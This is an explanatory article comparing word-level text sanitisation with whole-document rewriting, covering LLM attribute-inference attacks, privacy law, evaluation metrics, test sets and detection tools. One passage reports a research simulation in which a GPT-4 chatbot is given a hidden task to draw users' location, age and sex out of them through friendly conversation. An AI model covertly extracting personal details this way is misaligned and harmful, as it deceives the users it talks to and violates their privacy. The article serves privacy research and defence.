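# Removing the words that give people away: word-level text sanitisation compared with rewriting whole documents

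## What text sanitisation hides, and from whom

Text sanitisation means changing a text so that readers can no longer learn chosen private facts from it, while keeping as much of its content as possible. A hospital may want to share doctors' notes without exposing its patients, or someone on a forum may want to tell a story without revealing where they live. A text can reveal such facts even if its author never wrote them down. Some methods find and change only the words that give the facts away, while others have a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, rewrite the whole text.

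Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* with a short online comment. Its writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and mentions having "walked just by there to see it live" after final exams. The comment names no place, but "left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume who fell out of step behind Katy Perry at the February 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. Someone who could walk to the stadium after an exam very probably lived in Glendale. Both a language model and a reader who remembers the show can work this out.

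Standard anonymisation software doesn't help here because the comment doesn't name a city. The software recognises names, addresses, dates and similar details, and masks them by replacing them with a blank or a label such as [CITY].

### Identifiers, and what an attacker does with them

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies someone by itself, such as a full name or an email address. A quasi-identifier, such as a job, a town or an age, does so only in combination with others. Glendale has well over 200,000 inhabitants, so the city alone doesn't identify anyone. The final exams suggest a student, which narrows the group considerably, and an age and a sex found in other posts would narrow it further. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Latanya Sweeney in which a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, were enough to uniquely identify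 half of the US population.

Attribute inference means working out a personal fact from a text that may not state it, as with Glendale. Re-identification means linking a text without names to a particular real person. Attribute inference often helps with re-identification. An attacker who has inferred a town, a sex and an age can look for a match in public voter records. If only one person fits, the attacker can put a name to everything else in that person's posts, including a remark about depression. Inference can also do harm without a name, for example when a stalker already knows the account and wants only the city.

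European data protection law covers both kinds of identifier, so removing the names from a text does not take it outside the law. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", including someone who can be identified indirectly, for example through location or economic or social identity. *DPO Handbook* (Korff, 2025) also quotes a passage from the regulation's preamble that extends the test to all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the organisation holding the data or by another person.

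Whether re-identification is reasonably likely depends on who has the text and what tools they have. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* lists the draft's three criteria: the data must not isolate one individual through a unique combination of attributes, must not be linkable to another dataset about the same person, and must not permit any "specific and meaningful inference" about them. The first two criteria address re-identification. The third addresses attribute inference, and ordinary prose will have trouble meeting it. The board also expects AI to make re-identification quicker and cheaper over time, as LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes, so a text that passes today could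 fail in a few years.

### The attack of 2023

*Beyond Memorization* measured what language models can infer. Staab and colleagues took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. For each entry, they noted how certain they were and rated the difficulty of the inference from one to five. They kept the 1,066 entries of which they were at least "quite certain".

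The attack is a single prompt. The attacker model, the language model or classifier that attempts the inference, receives one author's comments with their dates and a list of attributes. The model plays the role of an expert investigator in a guessing game. It must reason step by step about the comments' content and style, then give its three best guesses for each attribute, most likely first. It chooses from fixed options for sex, income, education and relationship status, but can give any answer for location. In one example from the paper, a commuter complains about repeatedly getting stuck at a nasty intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

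GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the entries, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), and scored 86.2% on location. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the recorded age.

The answer key behind these percentages consists of the researchers' own inferences, which nobody checked with the Reddit users. Unlike the model, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. So the score measures how closely GPT-4 matched careful human readers. The key seems sound enough, since a second researcher labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of the 246 entries about which both were confident. But it contains only facts that a person had managed to infer, in comments from forums that the researchers picked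 because personal details tend to turn up there, so 85.5% is not the chance of guessing a random user's age or income.

Patient human readers could always do this sort of work, but GPT-4 made it much cheaper. Labelling the profiles took two people a week, a total of 112 hours, or roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in about 27.5 minutes for about $20, which is around four cents a profile. A human investigator needs a reason to pick a target, but at that price an attacker can scrape a forum, profile everyone on it and decide afterwards who is interesting.

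The attacker no longer needs training data either. Earlier automatic profiling required a labelled collection of texts for each attribute, and researchers had such collections mostly for age and gender. In a 2018 contest to guess the gender of Twitter users, the best system was trained for the task and reached 82.2% accuracy. GPT-4 reached 90.2% on a comparable sample without such training.

These results are now old and are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can do with unprotected text. In the 2023 tests, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest, and models have improved a great deal since. In May 2026, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) described the inference of personal attributes as central to personalised AI products as well as a privacy risk.

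Staab and colleagues also tested masking as a defence. They used Microsoft's Azure language service to blank out every location, address, person, organisation, event, date, age and number that it detected in the comments, then repeated the attack. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Masking worked best on the easiest entries, where the author had more or less stated the fact, and cut accuracy there from 85.0% to 43.9%. On entries of medium difficulty, where the fact was implied and took some reasoning to infer, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

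Such text can come from leaked chat logs as well as scraped forum posts, and a chatbot's operator can also try to draw personal details out of users. In a simulation, the same researchers gave a GPT-4 chatbot the hidden task of finding out its users' location, age and sex through friendly conversation. GPT-4 also played the users, who were invented people, and was instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real users might be more or less guarded than simulated ones.

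### Three meanings of "word-level"

If any word can give a person away, "left shark" or "hook turn" as easily as "Glendale", it makes sense to check every word. Several recent methods are advertised as word-level for this reason, but the label covers three properties that need not occur together.

Methods differ in how finely they locate leaks. A method may score each word or each token (the unit a language model reads, which is a word or part of one). It may mark spans, which are runs of neighbouring words treated as one item. Or it may only label the text as a whole, for example as revealing a city.

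Methods also differ in how much text they edit at a time. Some replace or delete single words and leave every other character alone, so anyone can check exactly what has changed. Others let a model rephrase a sentence or the whole document. The result tends to read better, but the model may also change words that didn't need to be hidden.

The label can also refer to the unit that a formal guarantee covers. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised procedure can depend on any one input, so someone has to define "one input". If it is a single word, the guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about that word, but it is much weaker for a document in which thirty words point to the same town.

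Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, criticise earlier defences for lacking "word-level precision". The phrase can refer to locating individual words or to editing them individually, and their own method, TRACE, is precise only in the first sense. It scores every token, adds up the scores for each word, and passes the highest-scoring words to a language model that is free to reword the text around them. Given the Glendale comment, a method of this kind might correctly single out "shark" and still return a comment that keeps hardly any of the author's phrasing. Conversely, a procedure that swaps every word in turn for a random neighbour edits one word at a time without locating the revealing ones.

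A claim of word-level precision is therefore incomplete until the reader knows which kind of precision it refers to. A text's author sees the editing, while an attacker cares about what remains in the text and hardly at all about how the words were found.

### The order of the work

Sanitising a text begins with deciding which facts to protect, which model will act as the attacker and try to infer them, and what else that attacker can see. It may have one comment or a whole profile, and recent agents can also search the web. A comment that mentions the left shark reveals little to an attacker who doesn't recognise the reference, but one with a search engine can look it up in seconds. Staab and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that every result of this kind depends on the strength of the attacker in the test, and that a text which defeats GPT-4 may not defeat a more capable model or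 one with more background knowledge.

The next step is to choose the measures, ideally before seeing any results. An evaluation needs at least two, because a blank page would score perfectly on privacy but be useless. One measure counts the private facts that the attacker still gets right. Another assesses utility, which is how much of the text's meaning, readability or usefulness for a given purpose survives.

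It makes sense to find and replace the leaking words only after that. In the Glendale comment, the obvious candidate is "left shark". Masking it leaves a gap in the sentence and removes the joke. Generalisation, which replaces a detail with a vaguer true one, might turn it into "this halftime show thing". That keeps more of the meaning, and perhaps more of the clue, than masking does.

The edited comment then goes back to the attacker, which may well still guess a city that has hosted a Super Bowl, since the author walked there and saw the show live. The date of the post would identify which one. In that case, either the mention of the walk or the date must also be removed, and the attacker tries again. Adversarial anonymisation automates this loop. One model guesses and another edits the text to defeat the guesses, until the guesses fail or a set number of rounds runs out.

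## How protection and lost meaning are measured

### Counting marked words

Long before language models could attack anonymised text, researchers were scoring anonymisation software, usually by comparing it with human annotators. Annotators mark every span they would hide in a document, and the software's recall is the share of those spans that it also hides.

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán et al., 2022) is a large test of this kind, built from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students in Oslo spent about 800 hours annotating the judgments. For each one, they received the name of one person to protect. They marked names, dates, places, jobs and other personal details, then labelled each as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave.

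Plain recall gives credit for hiding three of the four mentions of a name, although the fourth mention is enough to identify the person. Pilán and colleagues therefore count an identifier as hidden only if every mention of it is gone:

entity recall = identifiers with every mention hidden / identifiers that the annotators marked

They also compute it separately for direct and quasi-identifiers. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal details, had an ordinary recall of 0.71 on their test documents. Its entity recall on direct identifiers was only 0.46, because it missed every court case number, and a case number leads straight to the applicant. The overall figure hid this failure because quasi-identifiers are much more common.

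The annotators often disagreed. In the paper's worked example, both mark the same two direct identifiers, a case number and the name John Doe. But one marks "British" and a date as quasi-identifiers, while the other marks "Kingdom of Sweden", the same date and "researcher". Both may be right, since hiding different details can break up the same revealing combination. The benchmark keeps every annotator's version and adds up the counts. Presidio hides the date and "Kingdom of Sweden", which covers one of the first annotator's two quasi-identifiers and two of the second's three, for a score of (1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.6.

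Software that hides everything has perfect recall, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of hidden words that the annotators thought needed hiding. It weights each word by its information content, −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the hidden word given the rest of the document. Needlessly hiding a rare diagnosis therefore lowers precision much more than needlessly hiding "the".

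### Counting successful guesses

Even with these repairs, recall gives partial credit for hiding some of the clues to a fact. Staab and colleagues (2024) show the problem with a comment that begins "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". A sanitiser has to deal with both sentences to hide the writer's age. Removing only one gives a recall of about one half but no protection, because an attacker can still learn the age from the other. If the first sentence remains, the attacker can use the iPhone's 2007 release to work out that the writer was born around 1998, then get the age from the date of the comment. If the second remains, the age is in plain text.

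Adversarial accuracy measures this directly:

adversarial accuracy = private facts the attacker gets right / private facts tested

It requires an answer for each fact but no marks on individual words. It therefore suits rewritten text as well as masked text, because a rewritten document may have no spans that correspond to the original ones.

Measuring protection also requires a rule for which guesses count as correct. If the correct location is "Cleveland, Ohio" and the attacker guesses "Ohio", Staab and colleagues label the guess "less precise" and count it separately from correct ones. A sanitiser that generalises every city to its state can therefore score very well on location even though it reveals every state. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the text's author wanted to hide.

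Measures of re-identification test whether the attacker's guesses, taken together, identify a person. *RAT-Bench* (2026) estimates the chance of picking out the right individual from the attributes the attacker recovered, and counts the attack as successful if that chance exceeds 0.2. This threshold matches a common rule for releasing data, which requires each person to look the same as at least four others. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which extends the benchmark to Malaysia, keeps the threshold and also counts the recovery of any direct identifier as a successful attack. A text that reveals its author's sex and approximate age would probably pass this test, although adversarial accuracy would record two failures.

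Two papers that both report "privacy" may have measured different things. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers published since 2019 and found six notions of privacy, with some papers using more than one. Eighteen papers measured the removal of identifiers, and only nine measured attribute inference. Sixteen tested whether an attacker could recover the original text or link back to it, and sixteen reported a mathematical guarantee. Eight tested whether an attacker could tell that a record was in the source data, and eight measured how much of the original meaning survived, which they treated as a risk. The review also found that few evaluations tested more than one attribute and that most studies of text recovery used a single fixed attacker. This falls short of the standard in European law, which considers all the means reasonably likely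 to be used to identify someone.

### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose half the members of a forum are women, and an attacker guesses members' sex correctly 90% of the time before sanitisation and 60% afterwards. Two thirds of the accuracy remains, which sounds bad. But a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the attacker's advantage over the coin has fallen from 40 points to 10. The corrected score is

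advantage left = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

which here is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. A score of 1 means that sanitising achieved nothing, and 0 means that the attacker might as well not read the text.

"Chance" should be the best score an attacker can get without reading the text. If 70% of the members are men, an attacker who always answers "male" is right 70% of the time, so chance is 70%. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% then leaves (72 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.1 of the attacker's advantage over chance. Using 50% as the chance level would give 0.55 from the same data and make the method look mediocre.

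Staab and colleagues report raw accuracy, so their figures can't be expected to reach zero. Of the 1,184 labels in PersonalReddit, their collection of real Reddit profiles, 311 give the user's sex. An attacker who tossed a coin for those and got everything else wrong would still score about 13%.

### Attackers who know the method

Many studies of differential privacy use a trained classifier as the attacker. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) describes the two usual versions. A static attacker trains on unsanitised text and then classifies sanitised text. An adaptive attacker has access to the sanitising procedure and trains on text sanitised with it.

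Static and adaptive attackers can differ greatly in accuracy. In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025) used a classifier to identify which of ten people wrote a Yelp review. It was right for 96% of the original reviews. After a procedure randomly replaced words in the reviews, the static attacker was right for 42% and the adaptive attacker for 81%. Most of the clues to authorship evidently remained, and the static attacker did worse because it had not been trained on text altered in this way.

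A static test shows what an attacker without inside knowledge can do today, but the information may still be in the text even if that attacker fails. If an adaptive attacker succeeds, the information is certainly there. An adaptive attacker's failure is better evidence for the method than a static one's, though it covers only that classifier and that amount of training. The adaptive attacker isn't always stronger in practice. When Meisenbacher and colleagues tested guesses of Trustpilot reviewers' gender, the adaptive attacker scored 64% and the static one 67% at the mildest privacy setting. It seems safest to run both and report the higher score.

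A language model that receives only a prompt is closer to a static attacker, because it was trained on ordinary text but given no examples of what this particular sanitiser does. The GPT-4 attacker of Staab and colleagues is of this kind. An adaptive version might receive pairs of original and sanitised comments before guessing.

### Lucky guesses and stereotypes

Some correct guesses depend little on the author's words. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about which shade of lipstick the writer likes to wear. The sanitiser had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but GPT-4 still correctly guessed "female" from the topic. It isn't obvious whether the sanitiser failed, because it could have prevented the guess only by removing the lipstick, which was the point of the comment.

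The researchers leave the question open, but they had the attacker label each guess 1 if it rested on direct evidence in the text and 0 if it rested purely on statistical bias. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a five-point scale with "clear evidence in the text" at the top, and asks the attacker the same questions before and after anonymisation. Such ratings help to separate leaks that an editor could fix from those inherent in the subject. But they are rough at best, because they are a model's account of its own reasoning.

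A stereotyped guess can still do harm if someone acts on it, so there is good reason to keep it in the accuracy figure and report certainty alongside. It would also help to compare accuracy with that of an attacker who knows only the topic. If 85% of the people who post about lipstick were women, that attacker would be right 85% of the time by always guessing "woman", and only accuracy above that level would reflect what the writer's own wording gave away.

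### What happens to the meaning

Utility is harder to measure, because it depends on what the reader wants from the text. The simplest measures count shared words. BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, checks how many short runs of words in the edited text also occur in the original, and penalises edited texts that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

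Word overlap can rank a dangerous edit far above a harmless one. If a sanitiser deletes "no" from a doctor's note that reads "The scan shows no sign of infection", all six remaining words match the original, but the note now means the opposite. The rewrite "Nothing in the images suggests an infection" means much the same as the original but shares only two of its seven words with it.

Edit volume, the share of a text's characters or words that a method changes, has the same defect. The deletion affects one word in seven and the paraphrase nearly all of them. Pilán and colleagues give a medical example in which edit volume doesn't reflect the damage to meaning. Replacing "bronchitis" with "respiratory disease" keeps the record true, while replacing it with the name of another disease could mislead a medical researcher. Edit volume is still useful to an author as a measure of how much there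 is to check and how much of the original phrasing is left.

*RAT-Bench* treats a high BLEU score combined with a low risk of re-identification as a sign that a tool removed only what it had to. That is reasonable for software that masks words, but a model that reworded the text while keeping every harmless fact would appear to have removed too much. Ren and colleagues found researchers who interpret a high BLEU score, or a small share of altered words, in the opposite way, as a warning that too much of the original remains.

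Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two texts rather than their wording. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A good paraphrase scores much better on this measure than under BLEU. But texts on the same subject tend to have similar arrows even if they disagree, so a missing "no" may barely lower the score.

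A language model can also rate the edited text. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score readability and similarity of meaning from one to ten, rescaled the scores and averaged them with ROUGE. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) averages readability, meaning and a score for invented content, and reports ROUGE and BLEU separately. A utility of 0.8 in one paper is therefore not comparable with 0.8 in the other. Averages also hide what went wrong. Under Staab and colleagues' method, a fluent text that has lost half its content might score 1.0 for readability, 0.5 for meaning and 0.3 for ROUGE, which gives the same average, 0.6, as a clumsy text that keeps most of its content and scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

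Scores can also be biased if the judge shares the preferences or blind spots of the model that did the editing. In the main 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was the final attacker and judged utility, and in one version of the method it also did the rewriting. The researchers also checked their results with other attackers and with people. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses a judge from a different model family to reduce this bias.

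Human ratings avoid that problem. Staab and colleagues recruited 50 people and collected five ratings for each of 200 anonymised texts, half of them masked and half rewritten. The participants first rated how readable each text was and said whether it looked typical of something posted online. They then saw the original, rated how much of its meaning had survived, and said whether they would accept the new version as a replacement. Their ratings broadly agreed with GPT-4's. But the participants were judging synthetic texts they hadn't written. An author might object to a change of tone, or to the loss of a joke, that a stranger wouldn't notice.

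If a text has a definite purpose, the natural test is to use the sanitised version for that purpose. Meisenbacher and colleagues train one classifier on original reviews and another on sanitised ones, then compare how well the two distinguish praise from complaint. This measures what matters to a company that wants to sort reviews, but it reveals little about other uses. A long review reduced to "Terrible" can still be classified correctly, even though it has lost the details a restaurant owner could learn from.

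Fact recovery is a more demanding measure. Someone lists what the original conveys, and a reader or a language model checks which items remain in the edited version. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* does this with interviews. This check would reveal the missing "no", but probably not a loss of humour or tone unless they were on the list. The list also has to leave out the private facts, or removing them would count as lost meaning.

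### Putting both into one number

Relative gain combines a utility score U with an attacker's score P. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) gives the formula as

relative gain = (U after / U before) − (P after / P before)

If sanitising keeps 90% of the utility and leaves the attacker with 60% of the original accuracy, the gain is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Doing nothing gives 1 − 1 = 0. The formula gives utility and privacy equal weight, so a method that keeps 50% of the utility and leaves the attacker with 20% of the original accuracy also gets 0.3. A hospital might strongly prefer one of these methods and a forum user the other.

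Meisenbacher and colleagues subtract a chance level from each of the four scores, as in the corrected formula above, but their Yelp results show that this can give a very misleading result. In the test data, 1,618 of 1,730 reviews are positive, so a classifier that always answers "positive" is right 93.53% of the time. After one rewriting method had processed the reviews at its strictest privacy setting, the paper's classifier scored exactly the same, so it had apparently learned only that most reviews are positive. Yet the paper reports a relative gain of 2.06 against the static attacker, which would be an excellent result.

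The chance level for utility, 96.65, is measured differently from the classifier's own score. It is the F1 score, a blend of precision and recall, for the positive reviews alone when every answer is "positive", whereas the classifier's score is equivalent to plain accuracy. The classifier trained on the original reviews reached about 95.09%, which is below this chance level. Both halves of the utility fraction are therefore negative, and (93.53 − 96.65) / (95.09 − 96.65) comes to 2, as if sanitising had doubled the usefulness of the reviews. If the chance level is also measured by plain accuracy, the utility term is 0 and the relative gain is about −0.11. The problem doesn't affect the attackers' raw scores in the paper, which are a better guide than its relative gains.

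### The main test sets

Four collections of text recur in this research.

| Test set | Texts | Answer key | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalReddit | 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments | 1,184 personal facts that the researchers inferred | No |
| Synthetic conversations | 525 exchanges of one question and one answer | One intended fact per exchange, with a difficulty rating | Yes |
| SynthPAI | 300 invented people with 7,823 comments in 103 threads | 1,110 facts that match the invented profiles | Yes |
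| Text Anonymization Benchmark | 1,268 court judgments | 155,006 marked mentions, each a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave | Yes |

PersonalReddit is the closest to real online writing, but its makers keep it private to protect the users, so outsiders can't rerun the experiments on it. Of its 1,184 labels, only 53 concern income, 50 concern place of birth, and 23 are at the highest level of difficulty. The comments come from public archives, so a model may have seen them in training. Staab and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking models to continue 720 of the longer comments. The models reproduced little except well-known links, jokes and quotations. Models trained since then would need a new test.

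The same team released the 525 synthetic conversations as a substitute. In each, one GPT-4 chatbot asked a question and another answered as an invented person, in a reply meant to hint at one fact at a chosen level of difficulty. People then corrected the difficulty ratings and removed exchanges that didn't contain the intended fact. GPT-4 correctly guessed 94.7% of the easiest facts and 64.7% of the hardest. Because each conversation has only one answer, though, the set can't test how a sanitiser handles a clue that reappears in a different comment weeks later.

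SynthPAI comes closer to a real forum. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) gave language models invented profiles and writing styles and let them reply to one another in threads. Forty people who tried to tell the comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time. This is limited evidence of realism, because they saw comments one at a time and half of the comments in the collection have 69 characters or fewer. Stronger evidence is that 18 language models ranked in the same order of accuracy as on the real data, with scores about ten points lower.

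One reason for the lower scores is that the invented users were told not to state their personal details outright, whereas real people often do. SynthPAI therefore probably understates how useful simple masking is, because masking works best on stated facts. The users were also told to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles, which may well have encouraged stereotypes. The makers kept only labels that agreed with the profile, so the answer key leaves out cases where the text suggests something false about the user. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the posts are much shorter than those of real Reddit users and the posting histories smaller. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that some attributes had no examples at some difficulty levels.

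The Text Anonymization Benchmark is the only one of the four with labels on individual words, which researchers need to compute recall. Its documents are long, formal accounts of legal disputes, so a method that does well on them may do badly on slang and in-jokes. The unedited judgments, which name the applicants, are also on the court's website, where anyone can find them by searching for a phrase that survived the editing. The annotators had to work as if this were impossible.

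## Finding words by category, open disclosure or rarity

The cheapest ways to choose which words to hide don't involve running an attack. A tool can look for words of a known category, for statements that people make about themselves, or for words that a language model finds improbable. This invented forum comment shows what each approach would catch:

> I'm a nurse, moved here in May. Still jump when the castle fires its gun at lunch. Selling my bike, jo.park82@example.com

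The writer states a job and an email address, and the "82" may be a year of birth. The comment also reveals the city, because Edinburgh Castle fires a gun at one o'clock on most days.

### Patterns and named entities

Presidio and similar tools combine two techniques. One is pattern matching, which finds strings with a predictable form. An email rule looks for characters followed by an @ sign and a domain, so it catches "jo.park82@example.com". A rule for card numbers can also verify the digits with a checksum or look for a nearby word such as "card". *GLiNER Guard* (Minko et al., 2026) reports that fixed rules alone reach an F1 (precision and recall combined) of 100% for emails and 95.5% for bank cards.

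Named entity recognition finds details that have no fixed form. A trained model labels each token as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation, a date or none of these, and the tool joins neighbouring tokens with the same label into spans. In this comment it would probably mark "May". *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), a comparison of detection tools, lists names, places, dates, email addresses, phone numbers, card and bank account numbers and US social security numbers among the details that Presidio's built-in recognisers cover. Microsoft's Azure language service also works from a list of categories, but customers normally use it online, whereas anyone can run Presidio on their own computer.

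After masking, the comment reads "I'm a nurse, moved here in [DATE]. Still jump when the castle fires its gun at lunch. Selling my bike, [EMAIL]". It still states the job, and a reader can still infer the city. A recogniser would have caught the name "Edinburgh Castle", but it missed "castle" and "nurse" because they are common nouns.

Longer lists of categories help with cases like the nurse. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, collected every value of 240 properties of people, such as "position held" and "manner of death", from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used these lists and an ordinary recogniser to label 5,000 documents, then trained a new recogniser on the result. It detects words like "architect" and "robbery", which the ordinary one misses. In Wikipedia biographies, it found 84% of the words for demographic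 details such as jobs and nationalities. In court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, it found only 47%, and just 10% of the words it labelled as demographic were labelled correctly. Some of these errors are confusions between categories. If any personal label counts, it found 93% of the marked words in the judgments. However, the lists are unlikely to include details as unusual as a castle's gun.

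### How accurate the newest detectors are

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small, freely downloadable model that can run on a laptop. It looks for eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It labels every token in one pass, then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text so that spans have consistent start and end points. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that it found 98% of the relevant tokens in a large synthetic test set, and that 94% of the tokens it flagged were correct.

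However, the model depends heavily on clues next to the detail. The same researchers found that its recall for phone numbers was 92% on sentences like "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", 57% when the clue came after the number, and 32% when there was no clue. A reply to "what's your number?" that contains only digits gives the model no such clue.

Uppala compared Privacy Filter with Presidio, GPT-4o and GLiNER, an open model that searches for whatever categories the user names. The table gives F1 scores on English texts. A span counted as correct only if its start and end were both exactly right.

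| Test texts | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (synthetic, mixed) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gretel (financial) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| SPY (medical questions) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The score also varies greatly with the type of detail. In the customer support messages, Privacy Filter reached 0.98 for emails and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. The SPY scores are low partly because the answer key marks only details about the person asking the question, so a tool loses precision if it also flags the name of that person's doctor.

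The answer key for AI4Privacy also has questionable labels. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) had a language model relabel a version of the dataset under written definitions. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples had the label only in the original key. For example, the original key marks "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and chose the new labels about 70% of the time. Hsu and Berlin's detector, built at Cisco, is about a tenth of the size of Privacy Filter. Under the original labels, it still had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons with three larger models.

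Strict scoring can make any of these tools look ineffective. On *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merges ten public datasets, the best of eight systems, Presidio, had an F1 of only 0.14. The benchmark requires the exact span and the right category, so a tool gets no credit for hiding a detail under the wrong label, even though the reader can no longer see it.

A remark about a castle fits none of Privacy Filter's eight categories and none of Cisco's 12, which are all structured identifiers such as passport and patient numbers. De Bourcy and colleagues themselves warn against treating Privacy Filter as a guarantee of anonymisation.

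An early test against a language model showed that category masking leaves a lot of identifying information behind. Textwash, an open-source tool, replaces words in 11 categories with numbered labels, including a catch-all category for other identifying attributes. Its makers had 200 people write 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities, then ran the tool on the descriptions. In one about Mick Jagger, it masked his name, age and band but kept "lead singer", "charismatic stage presence" and "rock legend". In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave the masked descriptions to GPT-3.5, which named the right person in 784 cases (73%), whereas human readers had done so in 285.

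The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 to list the revealing words in the original versions of those 784 texts, and deleted the words it listed. The model still identified the person in 459 of them (59%). That was an improvement on Textwash, but the test included only texts where Textwash had failed, not the other 296. Celebrities are also especially easy targets, since the model had probably read a great deal about all 20.

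### Statements about oneself

People often state personal information outright. In *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained a detector for such statements on Reddit posts. It labels each word as the beginning of a disclosure, the continuation of one or neither, and sorts disclosures into 19 categories, from age and location to health and finances. Its F1 was a little over 65%, with credit for spans that partly matched the annotators'.

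In the example, a detector of this kind would probably mark "I'm a nurse" and perhaps "moved here in May". Unlike a word list, it has to use context to distinguish "I'm a nurse", which discloses the writer's job, from "the nurse was rude to me", which doesn't. It would have little reason to flag the sentence about the castle, which states only that the writer is easily startled.

A disclosure may also be deliberate. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, studied how people respond to AI help in deciding what to disclose. They concluded that a useful tool should explain the risks it finds, and that it has to consider where someone is posting, what people normally share there and whom the writer is worried about. For example, hiding "I'm a nurse" would achieve little on a forum for nurses.

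### Improbable words

A language model assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Revealing details are often hard to predict, so a tool could hide whatever the model finds improbable. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, do this at OpenAI in four steps. They divide the text into overlapping windows of a few tokens, compute each window's average surprise, compare it with a threshold, and mask the windows at or above it. With natural logarithms, the surprise of a four-token window is

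surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) / 4

Suppose the model gives "castle" a probability of 1 in 5,000, "fires" 1 in 200, "its" 1 in 4 and "gun" 1 in 5. The surprise is then (8.5 + 5.3 + 1.4 + 1.6) / 4 = 4.2. "Gun" contributes little because it is easy to guess after "the castle fires its". The change of subject to "Selling my bike," may well be harder to predict. If the three words and the comma have probabilities of 1 in 50,000, 1 in 4, 1 in 100 and 1 in 3, the surprise is 4.5. Any threshold low enough to hide the phrase about the castle's gun would therefore also hide the one about the bike, which reveals almost nothing.

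This problem matters much less when Surprise Masking is used to train language models on private data, which is the use it suits best. The masked tokens stay in the text, but the new model doesn't learn to predict them. Tyagi and colleagues trained a model on computer code containing invented private values, then tried to extract those values. They approximately recovered 66% after normal training and 2% after training with the strongest masking. Skipping a few harmless tokens did no visible damage to the model's coding, whereas every harmless word removed from a sanitised text is lost to the reader.

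On general personal details, the method can reach high recall, but only with many false positives. Its character-level F1 on *PIIBench* was 0.280. Masking every character would score 0.274, because 16% of the characters in the test documents belong to personal details. A variant that compares the text's probability under instructions to keep sensitive details with its probability under instructions to remove them scored 0.286. Privacy Filter scored 0.325 on the same documents, and 0.513 after the researchers adjusted its threshold. A fine-tuned detector scored 0.785.

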